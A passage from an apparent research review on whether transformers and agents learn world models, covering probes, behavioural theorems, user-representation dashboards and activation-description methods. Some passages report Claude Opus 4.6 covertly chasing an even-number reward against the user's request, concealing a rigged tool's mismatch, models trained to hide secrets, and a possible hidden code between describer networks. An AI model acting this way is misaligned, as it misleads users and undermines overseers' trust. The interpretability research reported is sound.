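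When a process has three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle. For one such process, the points form a fractal. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the transformer's 64 activations to the triangle and recovered the same fractal. The fractal also appeared when they fitted the map to 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the points collapsed to the centre, so the map alone had not produced the shape.

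In another process, many belief states share the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-symbol predictions. This transformer therefore kept distinctions that did not affect its next prediction, whereas the Othello networks tended to group boards with the same legal moves. The distinctions appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all layers, so a probe on a single layer could have missed them.

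These results show that a transformer can form a coherent state representation, and they identify what it represents. The processes had only three to five hidden states, and the researchers did not test whether the transformer uses the representation to update its beliefs. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) later described a way for attention to carry out such updates.

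In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) studied how large a transformer's representation becomes when it tracks several processes at once. They combined five processes into one stream of symbols. Representing every combination of hidden states would take 242 dimensions, but tracking each process separately takes only 10. The transformer's activations settled at about 10 dimensions, although nothing in the data labelled the five processes.

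Evidence from ordinary language is much weaker. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had one language model write ordinary text while a hidden variable with eight values, arranged in a ring, slightly altered the model's activations. A second model learned from this text, and a linear map from its activations matched an ideal observer's beliefs about the variable with an R² of 0.49. A control model trained on text in which the variable jumped at random, instead of moving round the ring, reached 0.41. Most of the score therefore came from recognising the variable's current value, and only a little from learning which value tends to come next.

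In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for similar structures in the language model Gemma-2-9B without planting any first. For five of the 13 candidates, the combined parts predicted the next word better than any single part did. Only one of the five also stood out when Levinson tried to steer the model with it, and its score of 0.42 was not far above the 0.36 of a randomly assembled group. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

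### How much coherence to ask for

Defenders of world models can argue that narrow training data caused some of these failures. Shortest routes contain little information about what happens off the route, and championship games leave out most legal positions. The results support this explanation. Variety probably matters more than quantity, since the network trained on noisy shortest routes did no better than the one trained on plain shortest routes, despite having ten times as many examples. But critics can answer that people seldom choose data for its variety. A language model or a scientific model learns from whatever people have recorded, which may be more like championship games than random ones.

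A second defence is that the tests demand more than a user needs. Two routes can fail the compression test because a single turn falls below a probability of 0.01, and Beckmann and colleagues showed that the score depends heavily on the length of the continuation. When they moved the destination farther away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, although the network still represented the right junction at the end of both routes. The detour results are harder to dismiss, because arriving by a legal route is an ordinary measure of success for a taxi, and the networks trained on shortest routes failed to do this after very small disturbances.

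The broadest defence is that a partial model may be good enough. Li and colleagues define a "local" world model, which works only in some situations, and speculate that this is the most we can hope to find in a general-purpose system. Critics reply that people adapt such systems to new tasks, for which the same model may not be good enough. In the Othello study, networks with better inductive bias scores were also better at learning new tasks, such as judging which colour had more discs on the board.

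Success on many tasks does not show that an agent has an accurate model either. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found no relation between the reward that a version of the agent TD-MPC2, trained on 30 control tasks, earned on a task and the accuracy of its predictions on that task. A theorem that sufficiently general agents must contain a predictive model does not apply to the taxi and orbit networks, which each learned one narrow task. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) points out that researchers have no agreed standard for these evaluations and that different tests can lead to different conclusions.

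### Testing what an agent learned by changing its world

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces WorldTest, which measures how well an agent can use what it has learned when its surroundings or its task change. The agent first explores an environment without any reward and can restart it any number of times. It is then given a definite goal in an altered version of the environment, and only its behaviour there is scored. The method therefore works for people as well as machines, and researchers do not have to guess how the agent stores its model.

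The researchers built 43 small grid worlds, including simple games and simulations of plant growth, with three tasks for each. The tasks require the agent to fill in hidden parts of a scene, notice when a rule changes, and plan a sequence of actions that produces a given arrangement.

They tested 517 people and five language models released in 2025: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, o3 and Qwen3. People did better than the models in every environment and on every type of task. The comparison somewhat favoured the people, because the human score for each problem was the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, while each model had one attempt. The models are well behind those of late 2026, so the size of the gap is out of date.

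How the models explored is more informative. People restarted every environment at least once and often repeated the same actions afterwards, as one would to check a hypothesis. Claude never restarted 31 of the 43 environments. Models sometimes wrote that the altered world contradicted a rule they had inferred, but still used the old rule to answer. Warrier and colleagues attribute the gap to weak experiments and a failure to revise beliefs. An agent can therefore score low because it never learned how the environment works, or because it learned this but failed to apply it, like the taxi network that had a good map but lost track of its position.

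## Recovering a model from behaviour alone

A low score on a behavioural test such as WorldTest has several possible explanations. A high score would be more informative if nothing could act that well without a model of its surroundings. Since 1970, researchers have tried to prove that such a model is necessary, and the main difficulty has been defining "model" strictly enough to make the proof meaningful.

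### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, studied regulators such as an airport control tower or the part of a cow's brain that controls blood temperature. The system is in some state s, the regulator responds with r, and together they determine an outcome z. Conant and Ashby called regulation successful if the outcomes vary as little as possible, which they measured by entropy:

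H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z).

The entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs. Suppose a regulator sometimes responds to the same s in two ways that lead to different outcomes. Shifting some probability towards the more common outcome would lower the entropy, so the regulator is not the best possible. In a best regulator, all responses to a given s must therefore lead to the same outcome, and all but one of them can be removed without changing that outcome. In the resulting regulator, s alone determines r. Conant and Ashby called such a regulator a model of the system because its states are a function of the system's states.

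Strictly, Conant and Ashby's theorem shows only that the simplest of the best regulators is a model. They acknowledged that other best regulators exist but called them "unnecessarily complex". They still concluded that the theorem changes model-making "from optional to compulsory", and that a brain must learn by forming models if it is to regulate successfully and efficiently. They also noted that "model" has so many possible meanings that one could seemingly make almost any such claim true "simply by adjusting the definitions".

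Thobani argues in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that a regulator can meet the theorem's definition of a model trivially. In one example, a golfer putts on a green that slopes so steeply towards the hole that the ball goes in at any putter angle. The simplest regulator holds the putter at one arbitrary angle, such as 63 degrees. A constant response is still a mapping, so the putter counts as a model of the hole's location, even though its angle would be the same wherever the hole was. Low entropy is also a strange measure of success, since a regulator that always produces the same disaster has an entropy of zero.

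### The internal model principle

Control theorists later developed a stricter result, the internal model principle. Thobani examines a general version by W. M. Wonham, which divides the world into a source of disturbances, a thing to be controlled and a controller. It makes four assumptions:

- The state of the source determines the states of the other two parts.
- When control is perfect, the full sequence of controller states reveals the state in which the source began.
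- The system reaches a set of good states, at least in the long run, and stays there.
- While the system is in a good state, the controller's present state alone determines its next one.

So different states of the source always go with different states of the controller. The controller then goes through a sequence of states that mirrors the source's, unlike a putter fixed at 63 degrees.

Thobani's counterexample is a bicycle with a suspension spring. The ground under the front wheel causes the disturbances, the spring is the controller, and the frame is what it controls. Suppose the change in the ground's height halves at every step and becomes zero once it falls below 0.1, so that a change of 0.8 is followed by changes of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0. The system is in a good state when the ground is level. Each height compresses the spring to a different length, and all four assumptions hold,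 so by this definition the spring contains an internal model of the ground. But the spring carries information about the ground only because the ground is pushing on it at that moment, so nobody could take it off the bicycle and use it to simulate the rest of the road.

One could amend the principle to require that the controller keep mirroring the source without any input from it. Thobani's counterexample is a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. The first wave either throws the rock up the beach or drags it to the seabed, and there it stays. The rock also emits radiation in a reliable sequence, which serves as a clock. Its location shows whether the first wave was high, and its clock shows how many waves have come since. Together they determine the height of the present wave. If someone groups the rock's states by the waves that accompany them, the groups mirror the sea exactly.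 But forming the groups requires already knowing the waves. The match comes entirely from the mapping, as it did when Sutter and colleagues matched an algorithm to networks with random weights.

Thobani therefore proposes a stronger criterion. A genuine model has variables that serve as predictions about its target, and the agent must be able to use those predictions to guide its behaviour. The model may also need to work to some degree when cut off from the target. The blindfolded wheeled robot is a mixed case by this standard, because it steered by its own predictions but they did not match the real sensor readings.

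### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, defend the old idea with a different notion of model. Let x be the agent's internal state and y the state of its environment. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set R of acceptable combinations (x, y) that the pair never leaves once it is inside. An observer can then interpret each internal state as a belief about the environment:

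ψ(x) = { y : (x, y) is in R }.

Suppose that a robot doing its job is in one internal state only when a door is open and in another only when the door is shut. An observer can interpret these states as the beliefs that the door is open and that it is shut. Virgo and colleagues proved that beliefs attributed this way always change consistently with what the agent does and senses, although the agent may forget details. The agent also always meets its goal according to these beliefs. Both results hold for every good regulator in their deterministic setting, without the extra assumptions of the earlier theorems.

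The result's drawback is that it also holds for a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so the observer can attribute only one belief to it, roughly that everything is as it should be. That belief never changes, whereas a detective's beliefs change with each clue. Virgo and colleagues accept that the doorstop's model is trivial, and they reject Conant and Ashby's advice that a designer should always begin by building a model. They also hold that the model depends partly on the observer, since someone else could attribute different beliefs to the same agent.

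This answers the counterexamples, but it means that successful regulation alone is no evidence of an interesting model. Judging whether a model is interesting requires knowing how far the attributed beliefs depend on the agent's internal state, and Virgo and colleagues do not yet offer a measure of that.

### Competence at many goals

In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can arise without explicit representations of it. Richens and colleagues tested this view mathematically, with stricter requirements for both the agent and the model than in earlier theorems. Their agent must be good at many goals, and their model must give the actual probabilities with which actions change the environment. They work out the model from the agent's actions and goals, which is the reverse of planning, where an agent works out its actions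 from a model and a goal.

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and the agent always sees the current state. The agent can reach every state from every other state. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability p.

A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, each to be achieved now, at the next step or eventually. The number of sub-goals is its depth, n. Goals can also offer alternatives, such as "repair the machine, or find an engineer and report the fault". An agent has failure rate d if, for every goal up to depth n,

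P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − d) · P(best possible agent succeeds).

If d is 0.1 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal half the time, this agent must achieve it at least 45 per cent of the time.

### Ten pushes at a sticking door

Suppose the robot in the grid world can now see the whole floor, and the door sticks, so that a push opens it with probability 0.3. An observer wants to find out from the robot's choices whether it has learned this probability, and offers it a goal that it can meet in two ways. The robot can start with a push and then open the door in at most k of its next ten attempts, or start with a step to the left and then open the door in more than k of its next ten attempts. Between attempts, it returns to the same square and waits until the door is shut.

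The robot cannot influence how often the door opens, only which alternative it bets on. The chance of exactly r successes in ten is

P(r) = 10! / (r! (10 − r)!) · pʳ (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ʳ,

and adding these up for p = 0.3 gives the chance of each alternative.

| k | At most k openings | More than k openings | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | More than k |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than k |
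| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | More than k |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | At most k |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most k |

As the observer raises k, an optimal robot switches from "more than k" to "at most k" at k = 3. Its first move reveals its choice, so the observer does not have to watch the ten attempts. Dividing 3 by 10 gives an estimate of 0.3 for p. An optimal robot switches at 3 only if p is between about 0.26 and 0.36. With 100 attempts, it would switch at 30, and the range would narrow to about 0.296 to 0.306.

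A fallible robot may choose the worse alternative when the two are close. With a failure rate of 0.1, it still has to switch at k = 3, because at k = 2 the worse alternative succeeds with a probability of 0.38, well below 90 per cent of the better one's 0.62. With a failure rate of 0.4, the robot could switch at k = 2, and the estimate would fall to 0.2.

The observer can repeat this for every combination of state, action and outcome to recover the whole model. The procedure is the same for every agent and involves no training on the agent's activations, so it avoids the doubt about whether a probe found the information in the agent or computed it itself. It also rules out the case of the golfer's putter, because an agent that always makes the same choice would soon fail.

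### How accurate the model must be

Each attempt involves two sub-goals, pushing the door and getting the required result, and the opening move adds one more. Ten attempts therefore make a goal of depth 21. For agents that meet the standard up to depth n, Richens and colleagues proved that the estimate p̂ satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) ).

The table shows the largest possible error for an agent with a failure rate of 0.1.

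| True probability p | Depth n | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.075 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 0.015 |

In the last row, the possible error is larger than the probability, so the agent could treat a one-in-a-hundred event as impossible and still meet the standard at depth 101. Guaranteeing an error below a tenth of p would require a depth of about 22,000. The theorem is therefore of little use to an observer who wants to know what an agent has learned about rare accidents. The agent must be right about events that are certain or impossible, because the error for those is zero.

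Deeper goals can also make up for a high failure rate. An agent with a failure rate of 90 per cent, as defined here, has the same guarantee as one with a rate of 10 per cent if its goals are about nine times as deep. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent cannot become good at long tasks without learning an accurate model, however its designers train it.

Richens and colleagues also proved that this does not apply to agents with only immediate goals. If people only ask a robot to achieve things in its next step, it has to identify the action most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. When asked to open a door, the robot may be right to push it whether a push works 30 or 90 per cent of the time. The proof uses a world in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then equally good whatever the probabilities are, so even perfect choices reveal nothing about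 them.

### A test on imperfect agents

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained ten agents on each of several amounts of experience, ranging from 500 to 10,000 random steps. The agents then chose between goals such as a run of successes and a run of failures.

All the agents violated the theorem's assumption. At every depth, each failed completely at some goals, so d was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. But their average failure rate was often low, and the procedure still recovered fairly accurate models. The models' average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate stayed within 4 per cent.

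| Steps of experience | Average error, depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Offering an agent deeper goals improved the estimates, but beyond a depth of about 50, giving it more experience helped much more. By then the procedure had probably recovered most of what the agent believed, and the remaining error came from inaccuracies in those beliefs.

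The procedure used only these agents' choices, but the agents were model-based, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model the researchers had built in. The theorem's main claim would have stronger support if the procedure also worked on agents trained without a model.

Two later papers change the assumption that the agents violated. One of them, *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026), proves that an agent with good average performance over a range of tasks must have a world model. If the agent cannot see everything, it must also have a memory that works like a set of beliefs.

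Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, consider agents that are suboptimal and base each action only on the goal and the current state. They show that, for any given failure rate, such an agent will exceed it on some sufficiently deep goal. Because no single failure rate can cover all goals, they check one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition. In a small grid world with goals of depth 100, their method guaranteed an error of at most 0.67 per cent, compared with 5.31 per cent under the earlier bound.

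Lu and colleagues also ran an agent in a maze with 625 states. When they placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed the check, the agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it, the agent behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops. The check requires the true probability of each transition, or a good estimate of it, so it can show where an agent's model is reliable in an environment the observer already understands, but it cannot recover a model of an unknown environment.

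### Random choices and hidden states

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation and that it sees the whole state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

An agent that chooses at random may favour an alternative without always taking it, so the observer looks for the k at which its preference changes. The failure rate must be below one half. An agent that tossed a coin between "at most k" and "more than k" would succeed half the time whatever p was. That is always at least half as good as the best possible agent, but its choices would reveal nothing. For m attempts, Cifuentes proved that the error is at most

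√( 2p(1 − p)L / m ) + 2L / 3m + 1 / m, where L = ln( 2(1 − d) / (1 − 2d) ).

With d = 0.1, p = 0.5 and 50 attempts (a depth of 101), the bound for an agent that chooses at random is about 0.12, compared with 0.075 for one that does not. Cifuentes finds the difference natural, since acting at random lets an agent avoid working out exactly which option is better.

The result for partly hidden environments holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is possible because the goals have no time limit. The agent needs to know p only for its first move, the choice between the two alternatives. After that it needs no knowledge of its surroundings, because an agent that moves at random will eventually reach the door and push it as often as necessary. The goals also refer to the true state of the environment, so the agent can achieve one without noticing.

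Cifuentes points out that the result could fail if time mattered. It does fail if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, because an agent to which everything looks the same can then be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities. The extension therefore gives little information about what an agent with limited senses has to learn to find its way around.

Cifuentes also simplified the goals. "At most three openings in ten" covers 176 different sequences of success and failure, but a choice between just two sequences, such as one success or four failures in a row, can be enough to estimate p. If p is 0.3, one success (0.30) is less likely than three failures in a row (0.34) but more likely than four (0.24). Comparing longer runs narrows the estimate, and the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the original bound. An agent can therefore be much less general than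 Richens and colleagues assumed and still have to encode the probabilities.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that an agent's policy encodes a predictive model, in the sense that anyone who can give the agent enough goals can work out the model. Richens and colleagues state that this does not show whether the agent uses the model, for example to plan. It also does not show where the model is inside the agent, because the procedure uses only the agent's behaviour.

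An observer could recover the probability of each outcome from an agent that only follows a lookup table. The environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome. Testing each with ten attempts requires ten goals, or 20,000 in all. A table with the right opening move for each goal, plus directions from every state to every other, would pass all these tests, but no part of it would have to calculate what follows an action. By Thobani's criterion, this agent has no genuine model, because it cannot use the recovered probabilities as predictions. The table would not help with other kinds of goals, so success at goals that the designers did not anticipate is better evidence of a model that the agent can use.

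The procedure can also miss a model. If an agent predicts well but plans badly, its choices will suggest that it knows less than it does. Similarly, one of the taxi networks had an internal map that was better than its routes. Richens and colleagues accept that probing may find the model in such cases when their procedure does not.

Another gap is that an agent can be good at many goals in one environment without learning what causes what. Suppose the light beside the door always comes on when the door is open. The robot could achieve every goal in this environment without knowing whether the door controls the light or the light controls the door, because the probabilities can be the same either way. If someone disconnected the light, the robot would need to know which controls which. In earlier work, Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that can adapt to enough changes of this kind must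 have learned a causal model, one that includes what depends on what.

### Whether interventions assume what they should prove

Richens and colleagues also criticise using interventions as evidence that a model exists. An intervention on the robot's "door" activations counts as successful if the robot then acts as a competent robot would with the door in that state. They argue that this amounts to assuming the agent stays competent when someone changes its situation. By the earlier theorem, an agent with that ability must already have a causal model, so the reasoning may be circular.

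Researchers who use interventions can reply that they test this ability instead of assuming it. The test can fail, and most edits to the Sokoban agent's own steps did fail in hard levels. When an edit works, the theorem about causal models supports the conclusion that the agent has a causal model.

The objection is stronger when researchers fit a mapping to make the interventions succeed, because the fitting partly guarantees success on the cases it used. A failed intervention is also ambiguous, because the agent may have no model or may have one that it uses badly.

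The behavioural method has a similar problem. The failure rate compares an agent with the best possible agent, and working out how well that best agent would do usually requires the probabilities the method is meant to recover. Richens and colleagues could calculate failure rates because they had built the environment. An agent's success rate alone gives a weaker guarantee. With the sticking door and k = 3, even the best robot succeeds only 65 per cent of the time, so an observer who saw that rate without knowing p could conclude only that the failure rate for this goal was at most 0.35.

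It is risky to assume that an agent is competent. Lu and colleagues proved that if an agent does badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which its behaviour looks competent. Suppose the robot wrongly believes that a push opens the door 60 per cent of the time. It will switch at k = 6, and an observer who assumes it is competent will conclude that the door opens about 60 per cent of the time.

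Richens and colleagues note that if the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, even if the model is wrong. But this use of the procedure assumes that the agent has a model, so it cannot prove that one exists.

If the robot's activations are available, researchers can check each method against the other. They could find the activations that seem to encode how often a push works and change the encoded value from 0.3 to 0.6. If the robot uses that encoding when it chooses, the point at which it switches should move from k = 3 to k = 6.

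## What language models represent about their user and their situation

Researchers can check what the robot has learned about the door by measuring how often a push opens it, and they can check a model of an Othello or chess game against the board. A language model may also represent things they cannot check this way, such as the person it is talking to, the words it is about to write, or the possibility that someone is testing it.

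Some of the newest methods use a second language model to describe such activations in plain English. Even a fluent description may be partly invented, because a language model can write something plausible about almost any input.

### A chatbot's picture of its user

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for representations of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They studied LLaMa2Chat-13B, a Meta chatbot whose activations anyone can inspect. They could not readily find real conversations labelled with these traits, so they had language models write 13,900 conversations in which an imaginary user had an assigned trait.

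They added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", to the end of each conversation and trained linear probes on the activations at the last word of that sentence. The added sentence could have prompted the chatbot to form a guess it would not otherwise have made. A second set of probes avoids that problem by reading the activations at the end of the user's message, just before the chatbot answers.

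To edit the representation, the researchers added a probe's direction to the activations in ten layers while the chatbot generated its answer. For each trait, they asked 30 questions, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, and generated two answers to each question with opposite settings, such as "female" and "male". An edit counted as successful if the language model GPT-4 correctly matched the two answers to their settings, which would happen half the time by chance.

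| Trait | Accuracy, added sentence | Accuracy, user's message | Successful edits, added sentence | Successful edits, user's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 96% | 90% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 91% | 80% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 93% | 87% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 95% | 93% | 97% |

The probes on the user's message were slightly worse at reading the traits but better at changing the answers. Yao and colleagues found a similar mismatch in video-game models.

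These results are good evidence that the chatbot represents its user and that its answers depend on this representation. The effects extended beyond tone to the content of the answers. When someone asked about travelling to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set its representation of the user's socioeconomic status to "low", it replied that there were no direct flights.

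It is less clear exactly what the chatbot represents. A language model playing a user who is poor may produce a stereotype, and the probes may have learned to detect it. Chen and colleagues point out that accuracy generally rose from layer to layer, which suggests that the probes were not only detecting the wording of the conversation. A comparison with an untrained network would be a stronger check.

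The researchers then displayed the probes' readings on a dashboard beside the chat, with controls for changing them, and asked 19 people to use it. After six turns of conversation, the readings for age, gender and education matched the users' own descriptions 78 per cent of the time. Across all turns, the readings were more accurate for men (70.4 per cent) than for women (58.6 per cent).

One man asked for advice on an outfit, and the chatbot kept suggesting dresses. The dashboard correctly showed that the chatbot represented him as female. Chen and colleagues saw several cases like this. The figure of 78 per cent therefore combines two kinds of error, since the chatbot may misjudge the user or the probe may misread the chatbot. Only the second makes the dashboard a poor guide to the chatbot's internal model. Comparing the readings with the chatbot's advice can separate the two errors, whereas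 comparing them with what users say about themselves cannot.

The controls also revealed biases the researchers had not anticipated. When the same man asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives and set the control for his socioeconomic status to "low", the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days.

### A rhyme chosen before its line

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it could start a line of verse without having planned how the line will end. *What's the plan?* (2026), which compares planning across a range of language models, credits Lindsey and colleagues (2025) with the first study of such planning in poetry.

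Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, the first line of a couplet about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The model's second line compared his hunger to a starving rabbit. To find out when the model chose the rhyme, Lindsey's team used a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates part of the model's computation using a long list of learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts in which it is active. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second.

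When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed the words leading up to the rhyme to suit "habit" instead. They also added the feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the end of the first line in 25 other poems, and the model ended the next line with that word in 70 per cent of cases. In one poem, a line about a peaceful night became one about a green meadow. The model changed the whole line to fit the new ending, which is better evidence of planning than a change to the last word alone would be.

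The experiment therefore addresses all three questions. The model represents a word it has not yet written, the researchers could identify the word, and the model uses it to compose the line. Adding "green" probably does more than make the model write about green things, because a general push towards a subject would not so often put the exact word at the end of the line. Some of the failures do look like a general push, though. In one, adding "rabbit" produced a line that ended with "a timid hare", which has the right subject but the wrong word.

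The plan also covers less than the Sokoban agent's, which includes many moves and the obstacles between them. *What's the plan?* notes that programs with limited ability to plan can rhyme well enough.

### Turning activations into text

Chen and colleagues had to choose in advance which traits to look for, and Lindsey and colleagues had to interpret the features they found. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that needs no list of concepts or labelled examples.

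The method uses three copies of the same language model. The first, the target, reads some text, and the researchers record its activations h at one token in one layer. The second, the verbaliser, receives h and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The third, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the original activations. If its attempt is ĥ, the error is

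‖h − ĥ‖²,

the squared distance between the two lists of numbers.

Training improves the verbaliser and the reconstructor together but leaves the target unchanged. The reconstructor learns from each description and the activations it should have produced. The verbaliser learns by reward: it writes several descriptions of the same activations, and training makes the ones that led to smaller errors more likely. The researchers measure success by

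1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where E is the average over many texts and h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing h̄ gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the score is 0.70. The trained systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

Without initial training, a verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received activations as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained it on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to read a text and imagine what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of it. As a result, the verbaliser's descriptions already resembled reports of thoughts before the reward had any influence. The researchers acknowledge that their request to Claude "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases.

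The reward does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the verbaliser and reconstructor could develop a private code hidden in the choice of words. To test for this, the researchers reworded the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the useful information in the descriptions seems to be in their ordinary meaning. The verbaliser could also copy the text the target had read. It sometimes quotes whole sentences, but it cannot copy everything because the training texts were longer than the descriptions.

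The method has found representations of the user that nobody had thought to look for and that probes for age, gender, education and wealth would have missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it answered in Russian, and the descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user even before the message mentioned vodka, the most obvious clue. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers suspected a fault in the training data and found that someone had translated prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

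### Changing behaviour by editing a description

The reconstructor also makes it possible to intervene by editing text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet about the carrot, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. At the end of the first line, the verbaliser's description referred to a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and rebuilt activations from both the original and the edited description. Let Δ be the difference between the two. They then changed the target's activations to

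h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength of the edit.

With a strong enough edit, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and usually chose "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activations outright with the reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku when the researchers used the layer that Lindsey and colleagues had identified. The descriptions therefore capture something the model uses to choose its rhyme, at least in part, although the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the edit may simply have made that word more likely.

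A second experiment avoids this problem. The instructions to Opus 4.6 included a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. The model nearly always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the descriptions of its activations did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the activations at the end of the formula, the model gave odd numbers more often than it did without the edit or after random edits of the same kind. The edit did not name the answer, so this is better evidence that the model represents which answers earn a reward and uses that representation to choose. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it with the public version of the model.

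### What the describer may add

The descriptions also contain many false statements. One description of the carrot couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the prompt. Another, of a text about Korean history, named a historical source that the text did not mention.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked such claims against the texts. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were true more often than isolated ones. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but not reliably enough to tell whether a single claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

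A false statement about what the model represents is harder to detect than an invented quotation, which anyone can check against the text. Suppose the activations encode only that the text is a multiple-choice chemistry question. The verbaliser is itself a complete language model, so it may infer that such questions usually come from tests and write "evaluation", even if the target model had not made that inference. Requiring a reconstructor to recover the activations from the verbaliser's text offers only limited protection, because the reconstructor could learn to treat "evaluation" as a synonym for "multiple-choice question".

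Independent methods can support part of a description. In one case, researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum to solve with a calculation tool that they had rigged to return 492 instead of the right answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the difference. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. They also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers then traced which features had contributed to the answer and confirmed that the model had computed it in advance. They took the references to deception as a sign that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive anyone.

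### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer specific questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained several on about a million examples with known answers. Some examples were questions about a chatbot's hidden instructions, others were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest required the oracle to predict the tokens before or after the activations it received.

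The researchers then tried the oracles on models that other people had trained to keep secrets. In one test, a model gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle identified the word in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that examined the model's internals.

According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), oracles are hard to evaluate because an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and then answer from that text alone. A correct answer would then show what a reader could infer from the text, not what the model had inferred.

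Karvonen and colleagues tested whether oracles can recover information that is not in the input text. They trained models on made-up facts about 100 fictional people, such as a favourite food, then gave each model only a person's name and asked the oracle about the facts. The input did not contain the answer, so reconstructing it could not help. The oracles were right about 14 per cent of the time for the open models and 35 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku, compared with about 5 per cent for an untrained oracle on the open models. They therefore recover some information that is not in the text, but most of their answers on this test were wrong, and they do not indicate when an answer is uncertain.

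Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that an unprompted description is stronger evidence than an oracle's answer to a question. Asking whether the model represents the user as Russian suggests a plausible reply, whereas the verbaliser gets no such cue. The researchers also found that rewording a question could shift the scores of oracles they had trained by about ten percentage points. Descriptions do have the advantage of not depending on a question's wording, although the verbaliser gets more general cues from the summaries it learned to imitate. With an oracle, however, a researcher can ask the same question about many activations and compare the answers.

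### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

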